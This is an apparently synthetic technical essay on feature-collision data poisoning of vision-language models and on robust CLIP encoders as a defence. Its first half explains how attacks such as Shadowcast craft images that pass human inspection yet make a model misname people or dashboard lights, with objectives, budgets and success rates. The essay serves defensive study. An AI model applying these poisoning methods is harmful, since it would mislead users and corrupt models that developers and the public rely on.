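# Adversarially robust vision encoders as a defense against feature-collision poisoning

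## How slightly altered training images mislead a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a language model that takes pictures as well as text and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs and to ask questions about images, such as what a dashboard warning light means. Developers train them on images paired with text, much of it from the open web or outside contributors, so a stranger could plant training examples that change how the finished model behaves. Security researchers call this data poisoning and the planted examples poisons.

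Feature-collision poisoning is a form of data poisoning in which the planted training example looks normal. The image is an ordinary photograph whose pixels the attacker has changed too slightly for people to notice, and the accompanying text is accurate. After training, the model describes one thing as another, such as mistaking one politician for a rival. The attack works through the vision encoder, the component that processes images, so one possible defense is to replace it with an adversarially robust encoder, whose output hardly changes when pixels change slightly. How much this could help depends on what the attacker needs from the encoder.

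### The model and its tuning

LLaVA, an open model used in many of the experiments on this attack, consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder turns an image into numbers called features. LLaVA uses the image encoder from CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained to produce similar numbers for matching images and texts. The connector, a small network, converts the features into the form in which the language model receives words. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *DP^2-VL*, write the two steps as $z = \phi(E(x))$, where $x$ is the image, $E$ the encoder and $\phi$ the connector. The result $z$ is a table of $L$ rows, each a "visual token" of $D$ numbers. The language model produces an answer from these tokens and the user's prompt. It has no other access to the image, so it cannot distinguish two images with the same features, however different they look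 to a person.

Developers teach the model to follow requests through visual instruction tuning, which is further training on images paired with prompts and suitable answers. At this stage they typically freeze the encoder and adjust only the connector or the language model, as Xu, Yao and colleagues explain in *Shadowcast* (2024). An attacker who downloads the same public encoder can therefore compute in advance the features any image will have during the victim's training.

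### Altered images before and after training

Altered images can do harm either when a model is used or when it is trained. In an inference-time attack, someone shows a finished model an altered picture and gets a wrong or forbidden answer. This requires control over the picture at the moment of use, which attackers often lack. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but can send messages of its own that end up in the filter's training data. In a poisoning attack like this, the attacker acts once, before training, and the trained model then errs on inputs that nobody has altered. Xu and colleagues add that an altered image that unlocks harmful answers mostly concerns the person who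 submits it, whereas a poisoned model misleads ordinary users who ask ordinary questions.

Both kinds of attack rely on small perturbations, which researchers usually measure with a budget, ε. Each color value runs from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 means that no value may change by more than 8, about 3 percent of the range. In symbols, $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where x is the original image, x' is the altered one, and the norm is the largest change to any single value. The budget doesn't limit how many values can change. A 336 by 336 pixel image, the size that LLaVA-1.5 takes in, has about 339,000 values, and the attacker may move every one in whichever direction helps. A person sees faint noise at most, but an ordinary encoder can return very different features.

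### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues devised feature collision for image classifiers. The attacker starts from two pictures. The base image, $b$, is the one to alter, and its label is correct. The target image, $t$, belongs to another class, and the attacker wants the trained classifier to give it the base's label. With $f(x)$ for the features in the last layer before the classifier's decision, the poison is

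$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta \, \|x - b\|_2^2 .$$

The first term pulls the poison's features toward those of the target. The second keeps its pixels near those of the base, and β sets the trade-off between the two. This version penalizes pixel changes without imposing a hard limit, although an additional run with a strict cap of 2/255 succeeded just as often.

In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues used InceptionV3, a network pretrained to classify photographs. They froze all of it except the last layer and retrained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 clean images per class and a single poisoned image. They repeated the attack with each of 1,099 test images as the target. The retrained classifier misclassified the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6 percent, while its accuracy on the whole test set dropped by an average of 0.2 percentage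 points. They point out that the set-up partly explains the perfect success rate. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights per class and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit any label.

A correctly labeled picture can still teach a classifier something false. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that its features lie among those of fish, very close to those of one target fish image. A classifier trained on clean data would call the altered picture a fish. The picture is still labeled "dog", and since its features cannot change, training can fit the label only by moving the boundary between the classes until the picture falls on the dog side. In the experiment, the boundary turned by 23 degrees on average. The target fish image has almost the same features, so it ends up on the dog side too, and no training example corrects this because the target was never in the training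 set. If one poison is not enough, an attacker can use several. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes altered frog pictures that surround an airplane in feature space, so that a boundary drawn around the frogs also includes the airplane.

The attack was weaker when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a smaller network. Training could then fit the poison's label by changing the early layers, which moved the poison's features back among those of ordinary frogs and left the class boundary almost unchanged. To succeed with any reliability, the attack needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and even then its success rate reached at most 60 percent. The attack is therefore strongest when the feature extractor stays fixed, as it usually does in visual instruction tuning.

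### Shadowcast

Xu and colleagues carried the idea over to vision-language models under the name Shadowcast, and their experiments remain the standard case. They replaced the price on pixel changes with a budget:

$$\min_{x_p} \; \|F(x_p) - F(x_t)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_p - x_b\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

Here $F$ is the vision encoder, $x_b$ the base image, $x_t$ the target image and $x_p$ the poison. The formula does not include the language model, and the attacker needs no access to it.

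Suppose the base image is a photograph of Joe Biden and the target is a photograph of Donald Trump. The poison image still looks like Biden and the text with it describes Biden by name, so a person who checks the pair sees nothing wrong. But the encoder gives the image features close to those of the Trump photograph. Before tuning, the language model would tend to answer "Trump" when given such features. Tuning on the Biden text adjusts the weights until the model answers "Biden" instead. A user who later submits an unaltered photograph of Trump gets the answer "Biden".

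This goes further than the dog-and-fish experiment, where the attacker had to choose one particular image in advance. Xu and colleagues collected 200 pictures for each concept, paired them at random to make the poisons and then tested on 200 further pictures of the target concept that had played no part in the crafting. What the model picks up is an error about a person or a kind of thing. They ran four tasks:

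| Base images, correctly described | Target images, which the model later misdescribes | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Donald Trump | A wrong name |
| Low fuel light | Check engine light | A wrong name |
| Healthy, nutritious food | Junk food | A misleading account |
| Activities good for physical health | Children playing video games | A misleading account |

Xu and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, tuning it on 3,500 clean image-text pairs plus a varying number of poisons at ε = 8/255. For the two naming tasks, they counted an attack as successful if the model's answer gave the wrong name and left out the right one. Thirty poisons, less than 1 percent of the data, raised the attack success rate above 60 percent. With more than 50 poisons, the rate exceeded 95 percent for Trump and Biden and 80 percent for the dashboard lights. The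 poisoned models scored close to a cleanly tuned model on GQA and VizWiz, two general tests of visual question answering, so a developer who ran only such tests would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

The other two tasks are harder to score, since a response can praise junk food in many different words. Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo judge the answers, and human raters agreed with it 99 percent of the time. In the video-game task, LLaVA-1.5 tuned on clean data already described the games as good for physical health for about half the test images, so part of any high score there is not due to the poison. The naming tasks are better evidence, but they also used a small tuning set, and fifty poisons might have much less effect among hundreds of thousands of clean examples.

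Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CBV*, found lower success rates for Shadowcast when they used it as a baseline. With poisons making up 5 percent of the data, it succeeded in 56 to 58 percent of captioning cases and 63 to 66 percent of question-answering cases on four models, including LLaVA-1.5. Their experiment differed from the original in that they tried to make models call people dogs in images with a hidden trigger pattern, and they optimized each poison for 300 steps, where Xu and colleagues had used 2,000. Still, the results suggest that the 95 percent for Trump and Biden is not typical of every pair of concepts.

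The two groups also disagree about what to call the attack. Xu and colleagues call it "clean-label" because the text and image agree. Guo and colleagues call it "dirty-label" because the attacker has to write new text for the poisons and cannot just alter the images in existing pairs. For a defender who inspects the data, the agreement between text and image matters more than who wrote the text.

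### Poisons made with a different encoder

All of this assumes that the attacker knows which encoder the victim uses. A poison that collides with its target in one network's feature space may not do so in another's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), an earlier paper on classifiers, addresses this problem by optimizing against several networks together, with the distances rescaled so that no single network dominates.

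Xu and colleagues made poisons with the encoders of two other models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and put them into the tuning data of LLaVA-1.5. Success rates fell, but the attack still mostly worked, and adding poisons made it work better. The one exception was the junk-food task with poisons from MiniGPT-v2. Xu and colleagues suggest that the attack probably transfers because vision models share weaknesses, so a perturbation that fools one often fools another, as researchers had long known from inference-time attacks. Shadowcast also worked in most tests where the images were compressed or randomly cropped.

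This result means that keeping the choice of encoder secret, or swapping one ordinary encoder for another, makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it. A replacement would have to differ in the property that the attack exploits, which is that changing each pixel by a few brightness steps can move an image's features most of the way to those of an unrelated image.

### Newer poisons

Later attacks have mostly kept the idea of shifting features and changed other parts of the process. *MP-Nav* (Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) improved how attackers choose which concepts and images to poison, without changing how the poisons are made. According to the paper, earlier attackers chose at random, so large amounts of clean data could dilute the poisons. MP-Nav looks for pairs of concepts that are close in meaning and for individual images that serve the attack well, and it strengthened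 Shadowcast and other attacks. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reran MP-Nav against an undefended model in *TraceGuard*, and it succeeded 94.33 percent of the time. Images of similar concepts presumably have similar features to begin with, so the perturbation would not need to shift them as far. If so, MP-Nav is a harder test for a robust encoder than an attack that pairs unrelated concepts.

Miao and colleagues used the technique to stop strangers from tuning a model on someone's private photographs so that it would reveal that person's name and relationships. Their perturbations, again at 8/255, push the connector's output toward the opposite of its original direction instead of imitating a target image. When the whole photo collection was protected, a tuned LLaVA recognized the people in new pictures in 2.14 percent of cases, against 94.00 percent without protection. With a fifth of the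 photographs left unprotected, the figure was 50.69 percent. The experiment gives an idea of how far eight brightness steps can move the features of an ordinary encoder. An encoder that resisted such shifts when they were hostile would presumably also undo the protective ones.

Guo and colleagues' own attack, CBV, drops the limit on pixel changes. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, redraws the most important region of a picture so that its CLIP features approach those of an image with the trigger pattern. The caption stays the same. The new picture is meant to look natural, but it need not stay close to the original pixel by pixel. In their tests, the attack succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of captioning cases, but Li and colleagues measured only 4.4 percent on an undefended model, so the strength of CBV is in doubt. The design still matters for the defense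 because a robust encoder is meant to be stable against small pixel changes, and an attacker who can hide large changes in a plausible picture relies less on small ones.

The older method is most seriously limited in preference tuning, a stage at which a model trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) poisoned this stage by altering only the images, at 8/255, and left every answer and preference correct. They used gradient alignment, choosing each perturbation so that training on the poison would push the model's weights in the direction that favors the wrong answer, rather than matching the features of a target image. The poisoned 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL identified Trump as Biden in 79.8 percent of cases, a red car as blue in 66.5 percent and a red traffic light as green in 98.0 percent. The same number of feature-collision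 poisons succeeded in 12.5, 1.8 and 2.2 percent of cases.

Preference tuning itself offered little resistance, because simply swapping the better and worse answers worked about as well as gradient alignment. Jian and Yang suggest that the meaning of whole responses is too fine-grained for feature collision, which researchers first designed for class labels. But feature collision succeeded in Shadowcast, where the responses were also free text. The studies differed in other ways too, including the model, the training objective and the learning rate, which was ten times lower than the peak rate in Shadowcast. The success rates alone do not show whether the poisons failed to reach their targets' features in the newer encoder or reached them without much effect on training. Either way, a defense that stops feature collision would not necessarily stop gradient alignment, which can succeed without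 any collision.

The encoder is a fairly clear place to intervene against the original attack. The poisons pass human inspection because the pictures look right and the text is true, and the language model only fits the data it receives. The misleading information is in the image features, which come from an encoder that the developer can choose. A different encoder might stop the attack if changing a photograph of Biden by eight brightness steps no longer gave it the features of Trump. Xu and colleagues tested no defenses, but they named adversarial training as a candidate, though they worried about the computation it requires and its effect on performance.

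## How a CLIP encoder is made robust and put into a vision-language model

Adversarial training is the standard way to make an encoder robust. The network trains on images that an attack has altered to disrupt its output as much as possible, within a set limit on the size of the change. Some developers briefly fine-tune a finished CLIP encoder this way and keep its output close to the original encoder's, so that a model like LLaVA can use it without further changes. Others train an encoder on perturbed images from the beginning, which takes far more compute, and then train a vision-language model around it. Both groups designed their encoders to resist inference-time attacks. Whether the encoders could also stop poisoning depends partly on which features the training keeps stable and on when the developer installs the encoder.

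### The search for the worst perturbation

Adversarial training alternates between two opposed steps. In the inner step, an attack looks for the change to a training image, within the budget ε, that makes the error largest. In the outer step, training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the error on that altered image. With $F$ for the vision encoder, $x_i$ for the training images, $z$ for an altered copy and $L$ for the error, the whole problem is

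$$\min_F \sum_i \max_{\|z - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(F, z) .$$

Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a network of this size. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works out for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the error, moves all the values a small step in the harmful direction, and pulls back any that have gone past the budget:

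$$z \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(z + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z L)\big),$$

where α is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the pulling back. Each step needs a pass through the network and back, which explains most of the extra cost of adversarial training. The encoder also learns to resist only the perturbations that the search finds. Ten steps are typical in this work, far fewer than the makers of Shadowcast spent on each poison.

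### TeCoA

Mao and colleagues published the first method of this kind for CLIP in 2023, under the name TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). It builds on the way CLIP classifies pictures. For each of $K$ classes, someone writes a short text $t_k$, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder $T$ turns it into features. CLIP then picks the class whose text features point in the direction closest to that of the image features, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. TeCoA fine-tunes the image encoder on the labeled photographs of ImageNet, a large collection for image classification, with the loss

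$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x, y) = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(F(x),\, T(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(F(x),\, T(t_k))}} ,$$

where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is small when the image matches its own class text better than it matches the others. Training computes it on the worst perturbed version of each image and leaves the text encoder alone.

This fine-tuning makes CLIP a more robust classifier but can make its features less useful for other purposes. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attribute this to two properties of the loss. First, the loss involves only the texts of the ImageNet classes, so fine-tuning can distort the features of concepts outside those classes. Second, it uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the feature vectors. Fine-tuning could double the length of one image's vector and halve another's without changing the loss, but LLaVA's connector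 does not normalize the vectors, so its input would be quite different. A developer could correct for the changes in length by retraining the connector, but Schlarmann and colleagues see no easy remedy for the distortion of concepts outside the ImageNet classes.

### FARE

Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), drops the labels and the text encoder. It keeps a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder, $F_{\text{org}}$, and uses its features for the clean image as the reference:

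$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|F(z) - F_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The inner step searches for the perturbation that moves the new encoder's features as far as possible from the original encoder's features for the unaltered picture. The outer step then updates the new encoder to reduce that distance. A feature-collision attacker runs a similar search, but for a perturbation that moves the picture's features toward the target's.

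The same loss also keeps the encoder's output on clean images close to the original. The inner maximization includes the unaltered image among its candidates, so the loss limits how far the clean features can move. If training drives the loss near zero, the new encoder returns almost the same features as the old one, and the connector and language model still work. This is why a developer can swap FARE into a finished LLaVA without retraining them. TeCoA's loss does not constrain the features in this way. When both encoders were trained at 2/255, the squared distance between new and original features on clean ImageNet images was about seven times as large for TeCoA as for FARE.

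Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that small drift in the features preserves CLIP's matching of images to text. For any image $x$ and text $t$,

$$\big|\cos(F(x), T(t)) - \cos(F_{\text{org}}(x), T(t))\big| \le \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|F_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|F(x)\|_2}\right) \|F(x) - F_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2 .$$

Let $u$ and $v$ be the new and original image features. A cosine is the inner product of two vectors scaled to length one, so the two cosines differ by at most the distance between $u/\|u\|$ and $v/\|v\|$. The difference between the vectors themselves contributes at most $\|u - v\|/\|v\|$ to that distance. The difference between their lengths contributes at most the same amount, because two lengths never differ by more than the distance between the vectors. The distance is therefore at most $2\|u - v\|/\|v\|$, and exchanging $u$ and $v$ gives the other bound.

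If the original features have length 10 and fine-tuning moves them by 1, their similarity to any text changes by at most 0.2. The bound also applies when comparing the new features of a perturbed image with the original features of the clean one, because the proof doesn't require both vectors to come from the same image. The bound is weak when the drift is large. If the features move by half their original length, it allows the similarity to change by 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The theorem also doesn't limit the drift itself, and training reduces it on average without guaranteeing that it is small for a particular image.

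### What the loss covers and what LLaVA reads

LLaVA's image encoder, ViT-L/14, divides an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and represents each square by a token, a list of numbers that the network's layers update in turn. A 336 by 336 pixel image gives 576 of these patch tokens. An additional class token summarizes the whole image, and CLIP compares this summary with text.

FARE's loss covers only the class token, although LLaVA uses all the tokens from the second-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues report in an appendix that including every token in the loss took more memory and computation and did not improve the results, so they kept the simpler version.

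Training on the class token alone may be harmless when the attack targets LLaVA's answers, but it is more of a problem for feature collision. An attacker who wants LLaVA to mistake one picture for another has reason to imitate the target's patch tokens, which FARE constrains only indirectly. The class token draws its content from the patch tokens, so training that stabilizes it should also stabilize much of what goes into it. But the last layer could learn to ignore a disturbance in the patch tokens. The loss would then be low, while LLaVA, which takes its input from the layer before, would still receive the full disturbance. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the class token and its similarity to text. Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far perturbations move the features, but they used the training loss to do so, and their measurements therefore cover only the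 class token too.

Indirect evidence suggests that the patch tokens also become more stable. Attacks on the full LLaVA model, which could act through every token it reads, did much less damage with a FARE encoder than with the ordinary CLIP encoder. However, those attacks tried to change the model's answer rather than match the features of another image.

### Later changes to the objective

Like FARE, most later methods fine-tune the encoder briefly and then swap it in, but they change the training objective. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) lists several that came from image classification. PMG-AFT uses the original CLIP's knowledge to keep fine-tuning from eroding it, and TGA-ZSR stabilizes which parts of the image the encoder attends to for a given text. The methods below matter more here because they were tested inside vision-language models.

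Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced FARE's squared distance with the cosine. They argue that distances between long feature vectors become nearly uniform, so that a clean image and its perturbed version may seem about as far apart as two unrelated pictures, and that direction captures meaning better. With $R_c$ for the clean features and $R_p$ for the perturbed ones, the loss is

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(R_p, \mathrm{sg}(R_c)\big) + \cos\big(R_c, \mathrm{sg}(R_p)\big)\Big] .$$

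Here sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the enclosed features as fixed and adjusts only the features they are compared with. Without it, the encoder could minimize the loss by giving every image the same features, which would be stable but useless for telling images apart.

Sim-CLIP also drops the frozen original encoder. Both sets of features come from the encoder being trained, so the loss does not keep the clean features close to those that LLaVA's connector was trained on. The loss also ignores the length of the vectors, one of the faults that Schlarmann and colleagues found in TeCoA. Hossain and Imteaj kept the connector and language model frozen, and the encoder still worked, presumably because two passes over ImageNet at a low learning rate do not change the features much. Their description of the inner step is inconsistent because the formula uses each image's true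 label, while the training set-up discards labels.

*SLADE*, a follow-up by Hossain and Imteaj, splits the objective into a global part and a part that aligns clean and perturbed images patch by patch. A weight λ sets the balance, from only the global part at 0 to only the patch part at 1, and captions of attacked images were best at 0.6. This design comes closest to filling the gap in FARE's loss, and the result seems to conflict with Schlarmann and colleagues' finding that extra tokens brought no improvement. But SLADE's patches measure 32 by 32 pixels, so they do not correspond one to one to the tokens that LLaVA receives. Hossain and Imteaj also tried patches of 16 by 16, which scored slightly higher but took more computation to train. As in Sim-CLIP, the stop-gradient was essential, because without it the loss fell to its minimum of −1 almost at once.

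Early in adversarial fine-tuning, especially with a large perturbation budget, training for robustness can move the features of clean images away from the originals before the encoder has become stable. *LORE* (2025) therefore adds an explicit constraint that keeps these features close to the originals, and enforces it throughout training with a Lagrangian. In such methods, the penalty for violating the constraint adjusts during training, so nobody has to fix the trade-off between clean and perturbed images in advance.

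AdPO, by Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *ADPO*, moves the objective from the features to the answers. It borrows preference optimization, in which a model learns to favor one answer over another relative to a frozen reference copy of itself. Here the model writes both answers. The preferred one, $y_w$, is its description of the clean image $x$, and the rejected one, $y_l$, is its description of the perturbed image $z$:

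$$L_{\text{PIO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid z)}\right) .$$

In this formula, π is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, σ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference affects training. The loss rewards good answers to clean images and discourages bad answers to perturbed ones, but it doesn't reward good answers to perturbed images. A second term does, and it gives more weight to words the model is already confident about.

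AdPO trains only the image encoder and generates perturbations with the same inner maximization as FARE. Training with a 7-billion-parameter model would take a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues used a smaller model with a 450-million-parameter language model, then moved the encoder into LLaVA. Because the answers depend on the language model's input, AdPO's training affects the patch tokens as well as the summary. It keeps the wording of answers stable, but features that are not close to each other can still lead to the same wording.

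The most recent drop-in method is DAFT, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, published in July. It brings text back in, as full captions instead of class names:

$$L_{\text{DAFT}} = \max\!\big(\cos(F(z), T(c^-)) - \cos(F(z), T(c^+)) + a,\; 0\big) + \gamma \, \|F(z) - F_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The last term is FARE's loss. In the first, $c^+$ is the image's own caption and $c^-$ is the wrong caption in the batch that most resembles the perturbed image. The term is zero once the right caption scores higher than the wrong one by the margin $a = 0.2$. Using the least similar caption in the batch instead left the encoder with almost no robustness, because the comparison was too easy for it to learn anything. The captions added about 2 percent to FARE's training time per step. Both terms apply to the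 features that CLIP compares with text, so DAFT does not close the gap between the summary and the patch tokens.

### Training for robustness from the start

A drop-in encoder must resist small perturbations and also reproduce a non-robust encoder's features on clean images. These requirements may conflict. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that the second requirement limits how robust the encoder can be. The alternative is to let the encoder learn different features and train the language model to use them.

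Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, did this by repeating CLIP's original training with perturbed images. In ordinary CLIP training, each image in a batch has to match its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and each caption its own image. Their inner step looks for perturbations that make the wrong pairs match:

$$\min_F \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_{\text{con}}(x + \delta, y) ,$$

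where $L_{\text{con}}$ is CLIP's usual matching loss and $y$ stands for the captions. TeCoA's loss is similar in spirit, but it has only ImageNet's class names to work with. Here the text consists of web captions mixed in equal parts with synthetic ones, which cover far more of the things a user might photograph. The text encoder trains on clean data beforehand and then stays frozen.

Wang and colleagues trained the encoder, ΔCLIP, in three stages to save computation. The first stage used about 5.12 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels with two attack steps per sample, the second used 512 million at 224 by 224 with three steps, and the third used 128 million at 336 by 336 with four. Only the third stage used a perturbation budget of 8/255, the same as Shadowcast's poisons. The table compares the training budgets and reported costs.

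| Encoder | Training images | Attack steps per image | Budget ε | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, original version | ImageNet, 10 passes | 2 | 1/255 | Not given |
| FARE | ImageNet, 2 passes | 10 | 2/255 or 4/255 | About 0.2 percent of CLIP's original training |
| Sim-CLIP | ImageNet, 2 passes | 10 | 2/255 or 4/255 | Not given |
| AdPO | ImageNet, 2 passes | 10 | 2/255 | Comparable to earlier fine-tuning |
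| DAFT | COCO photographs with captions | 10 | 4/255 | Two A100 processors, time per step close to FARE's |
| ΔCLIP | 5.76 billion samples from the web | 2 to 4 | 4/255, then 8/255 | About a week on a TPU v4-512 pod |

The original TeCoA encoder was smaller than the one in LLaVA, so Schlarmann and colleagues trained their own TeCoA encoders at 2/255 and 4/255 for comparison. Papers often mark the training budget with a superscript, as in FARE² and FARE⁴. FARE trained for two passes over ImageNet, or roughly 2.6 million images, while ΔCLIP trained on more than 2,000 times as many samples.

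Wang and colleagues suggest that their models can serve as drop-in replacements for CLIP and LLaVA, which is true for a developer who has not yet trained a vision-language model. Because ΔCLIP's features have no particular relation to those of OpenAI's encoder, they used the standard recipe to train LLaVA with ΔCLIP as its vision encoder.

They then added a second defense, adversarial visual instruction tuning. An attack perturbs each tuning image so that the model predicts the wrong next word, and training teaches the model to predict the right one anyway. This took about a day and a half on four machines with eight A5000 processors each. When Wang and colleagues tried the same tuning on a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, the model collapsed. Malik and colleagues saw the same failure, and the score for captions of clean images fell by almost half. A developer who adversarially tunes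 the rest of the model instead of using a robust encoder is therefore likely to end up with a worse model.

The two groups differ on whether to keep training the encoder at this stage. Wang and colleagues train it at a twentieth of the usual learning rate. Malik and colleagues tried both options and found that updating the encoder made the model less robust to their strongest attack, so they froze it and trained only the connector and the language model. They also found little benefit in adding perturbations during the earlier stage, when the connector first learns to translate image features.

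### Which encoders will fit

Retraining LLaVA takes long enough that a developer would like to know beforehand whether an encoder is worth the trouble. A network can be very robust at sorting ImageNet photographs and still have lost the detail a language model needs. Malik and colleagues devised a cheaper test. They freeze the robust encoder $F_r$ and train only a single matrix $W$ that translates its features into those of ordinary CLIP:

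$$\min_W \; 1 - \cos\big(F_{\text{CLIP}}(x),\, W F_r(x)\big) ,$$

averaged over a batch of images. They then classify pictures with the translated features and CLIP's text encoder, under PGD attack with a budget of 1/255. A single matrix can only recombine the features linearly. If the translated features still match the right texts, the robust encoder must already have organized its features much as CLIP does.

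Malik and colleagues tested four encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone, which did poorly, and two large encoders from the AdvXL family, which did well. AdvXL's developers had trained these two on perturbed images and captions from the web and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. Full training of LLaVA confirmed the test's prediction for the encoders the team kept. The only one of these trained on ImageNet alone, a ViT-B/16, produced a LLaVA that was weak on both clean and perturbed images. The best results came from two AdvXL versions without the final ImageNet stage, which suggests that fine-tuning for classification discards something useful.

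Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on images together with text is the decisive factor, and that scale alone is not enough. Their comparison does not fully separate the two, because the encoders trained with captions also saw far more data, and no encoder in the test was trained adversarially on web-scale images without text. The claim that staying close to CLIP's features limits robustness has a similar problem. The drop-in encoders were trained for two passes over ImageNet, while the encoders they were compared with were trained on web-scale data. Neither Malik and colleagues nor the *Double Visual Defense* group trained an encoder with FARE's loss at the larger scale, so the limit may come from the constraint, the short training or both.

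### Swapping or retraining against a poison

A developer can install a robust encoder any time before deployment to defend against inference-time attacks, but has to install it before tuning on the poisoned data to defend against poisoning. For models that adjust the encoder during tuning, Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after the whole model has finished training, which would be too late to stop a poison. If a developer tuned LLaVA on Shadowcast's Biden poisons with the ordinary encoder and then swapped in FARE, a clean photograph of Trump would still produce nearly the original features, because FARE's loss preserves them, and the model would still answer "Biden".

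A developer who wants to tune a finished LLaVA further on new data can swap in a drop-in encoder first and then tune. Xu and colleagues attacked finished models that were tuned further. TeCoA's changes in feature length should matter less here than in a swap without tuning, because the connector can adapt to them if the developer trains it too. But the swap doesn't protect against poisons that the model absorbed in earlier tuning with the ordinary encoder.

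Retraining LLaVA around a robust encoder puts the defense in place for both stages of its training, including the first, in which the connector learns from a large collection of image-text pairs. The developer may not need to train the encoder, since the AdvXL encoders are publicly available. The developer still has to train LLaVA again, and also run the attack steps if they want adversarial tuning.

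## The case that a robust encoder makes the poison visible

The argument for a robust encoder is that an attacker limited to small perturbations could no longer reach the target's features. A larger perturbation might reach them, but the image would then look wrong to anyone who checked it.

One of these two claims can be true while the other is false, and they need different evidence. Whether a small perturbation can produce a collision depends on distances between features, which a developer can measure. A proper test of whether a collision from a larger change looks wrong to people requires human subjects.

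### The distance a poison has to cover

Let $F$ be the encoder, $x_b$ the base image, $x_t$ the target image and $x_p$ the poison. The direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third, so

$$\|F(x_b) - F(x_t)\| \le \|F(x_b) - F(x_p)\| + \|F(x_p) - F(x_t)\| .$$

This is the triangle inequality. Write $D$ for the distance on the left, between the features of the base and those of the target. Write $M$ for the farthest that any perturbation within the budget can move the base's features. Rearranging gives

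$$\|F(x_p) - F(x_t)\| \ge D - M .$$

In a perfect collision the left side is zero, which requires $M$ to be at least as large as $D$. If $M$ is well below $D$, every poison within the budget stays at least $D - M$ away from the target. This limit holds for any algorithm and any number of steps, even if the attacker has downloaded the robust encoder and designs poisons against it. A poison that gets only partway to the target might still have some effect, but it would not be a collision.

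The attacker is probably worse off than the inequality implies, because $M$ allows for movement in the easiest direction, while a poison has to move toward one particular target, which may lie in a different direction.

### How far the features of CLIP and FARE move

Schlarmann and colleagues published figures that give a rough idea of $M$. They ran a 100-step attack at 4/255 on each of 500 ImageNet images, pushing the features as far as possible from those that the original CLIP gives the clean image. They also recorded how far fine-tuning alone had shifted the features of the clean images. Their figures are mean squared distances, so the table adds the square roots, which are on the same scale as $D$ and $M$.

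| Encoder | Clean image: mean squared distance from original CLIP features (root) | Perturbed image: mean squared distance from the same point (root) | Upper estimate of $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.0 (0.0) | 903.8 (30.1) | 30 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 (5.7) | 103.9 (10.2) | 16 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 (6.9) | 81.9 (9.0) | 16 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 236.9 (15.4) | 301.9 (17.4) | 33 |
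| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 (17.1) | 335.0 (18.3) | 35 |

The attack moved ordinary CLIP's features by about 30, while the perturbed features of the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 ended up only about 9 from the reference point. The second figure may understate how far FARE's features moved, because the reference point is the original CLIP's output and FARE's clean features already lie about 7 from it. If the perturbation carried them to a point 9 away on the opposite side, they moved 16, which is the upper estimate in the last column. The true figure is probably lower, because unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions tend to be nearly at right angles. If the shifts from fine-tuning and from the perturbation are at right angles, the perturbation moved the features by about 6, the square root of 81.9 − 47.6 (the squared distances from the reference point after and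 before the perturbation).

For TeCoA, the upper estimate is too loose to be useful. Its perturbed features are barely farther from the reference point than its clean ones, so they may be quite stable, but these measurements cannot confirm this.

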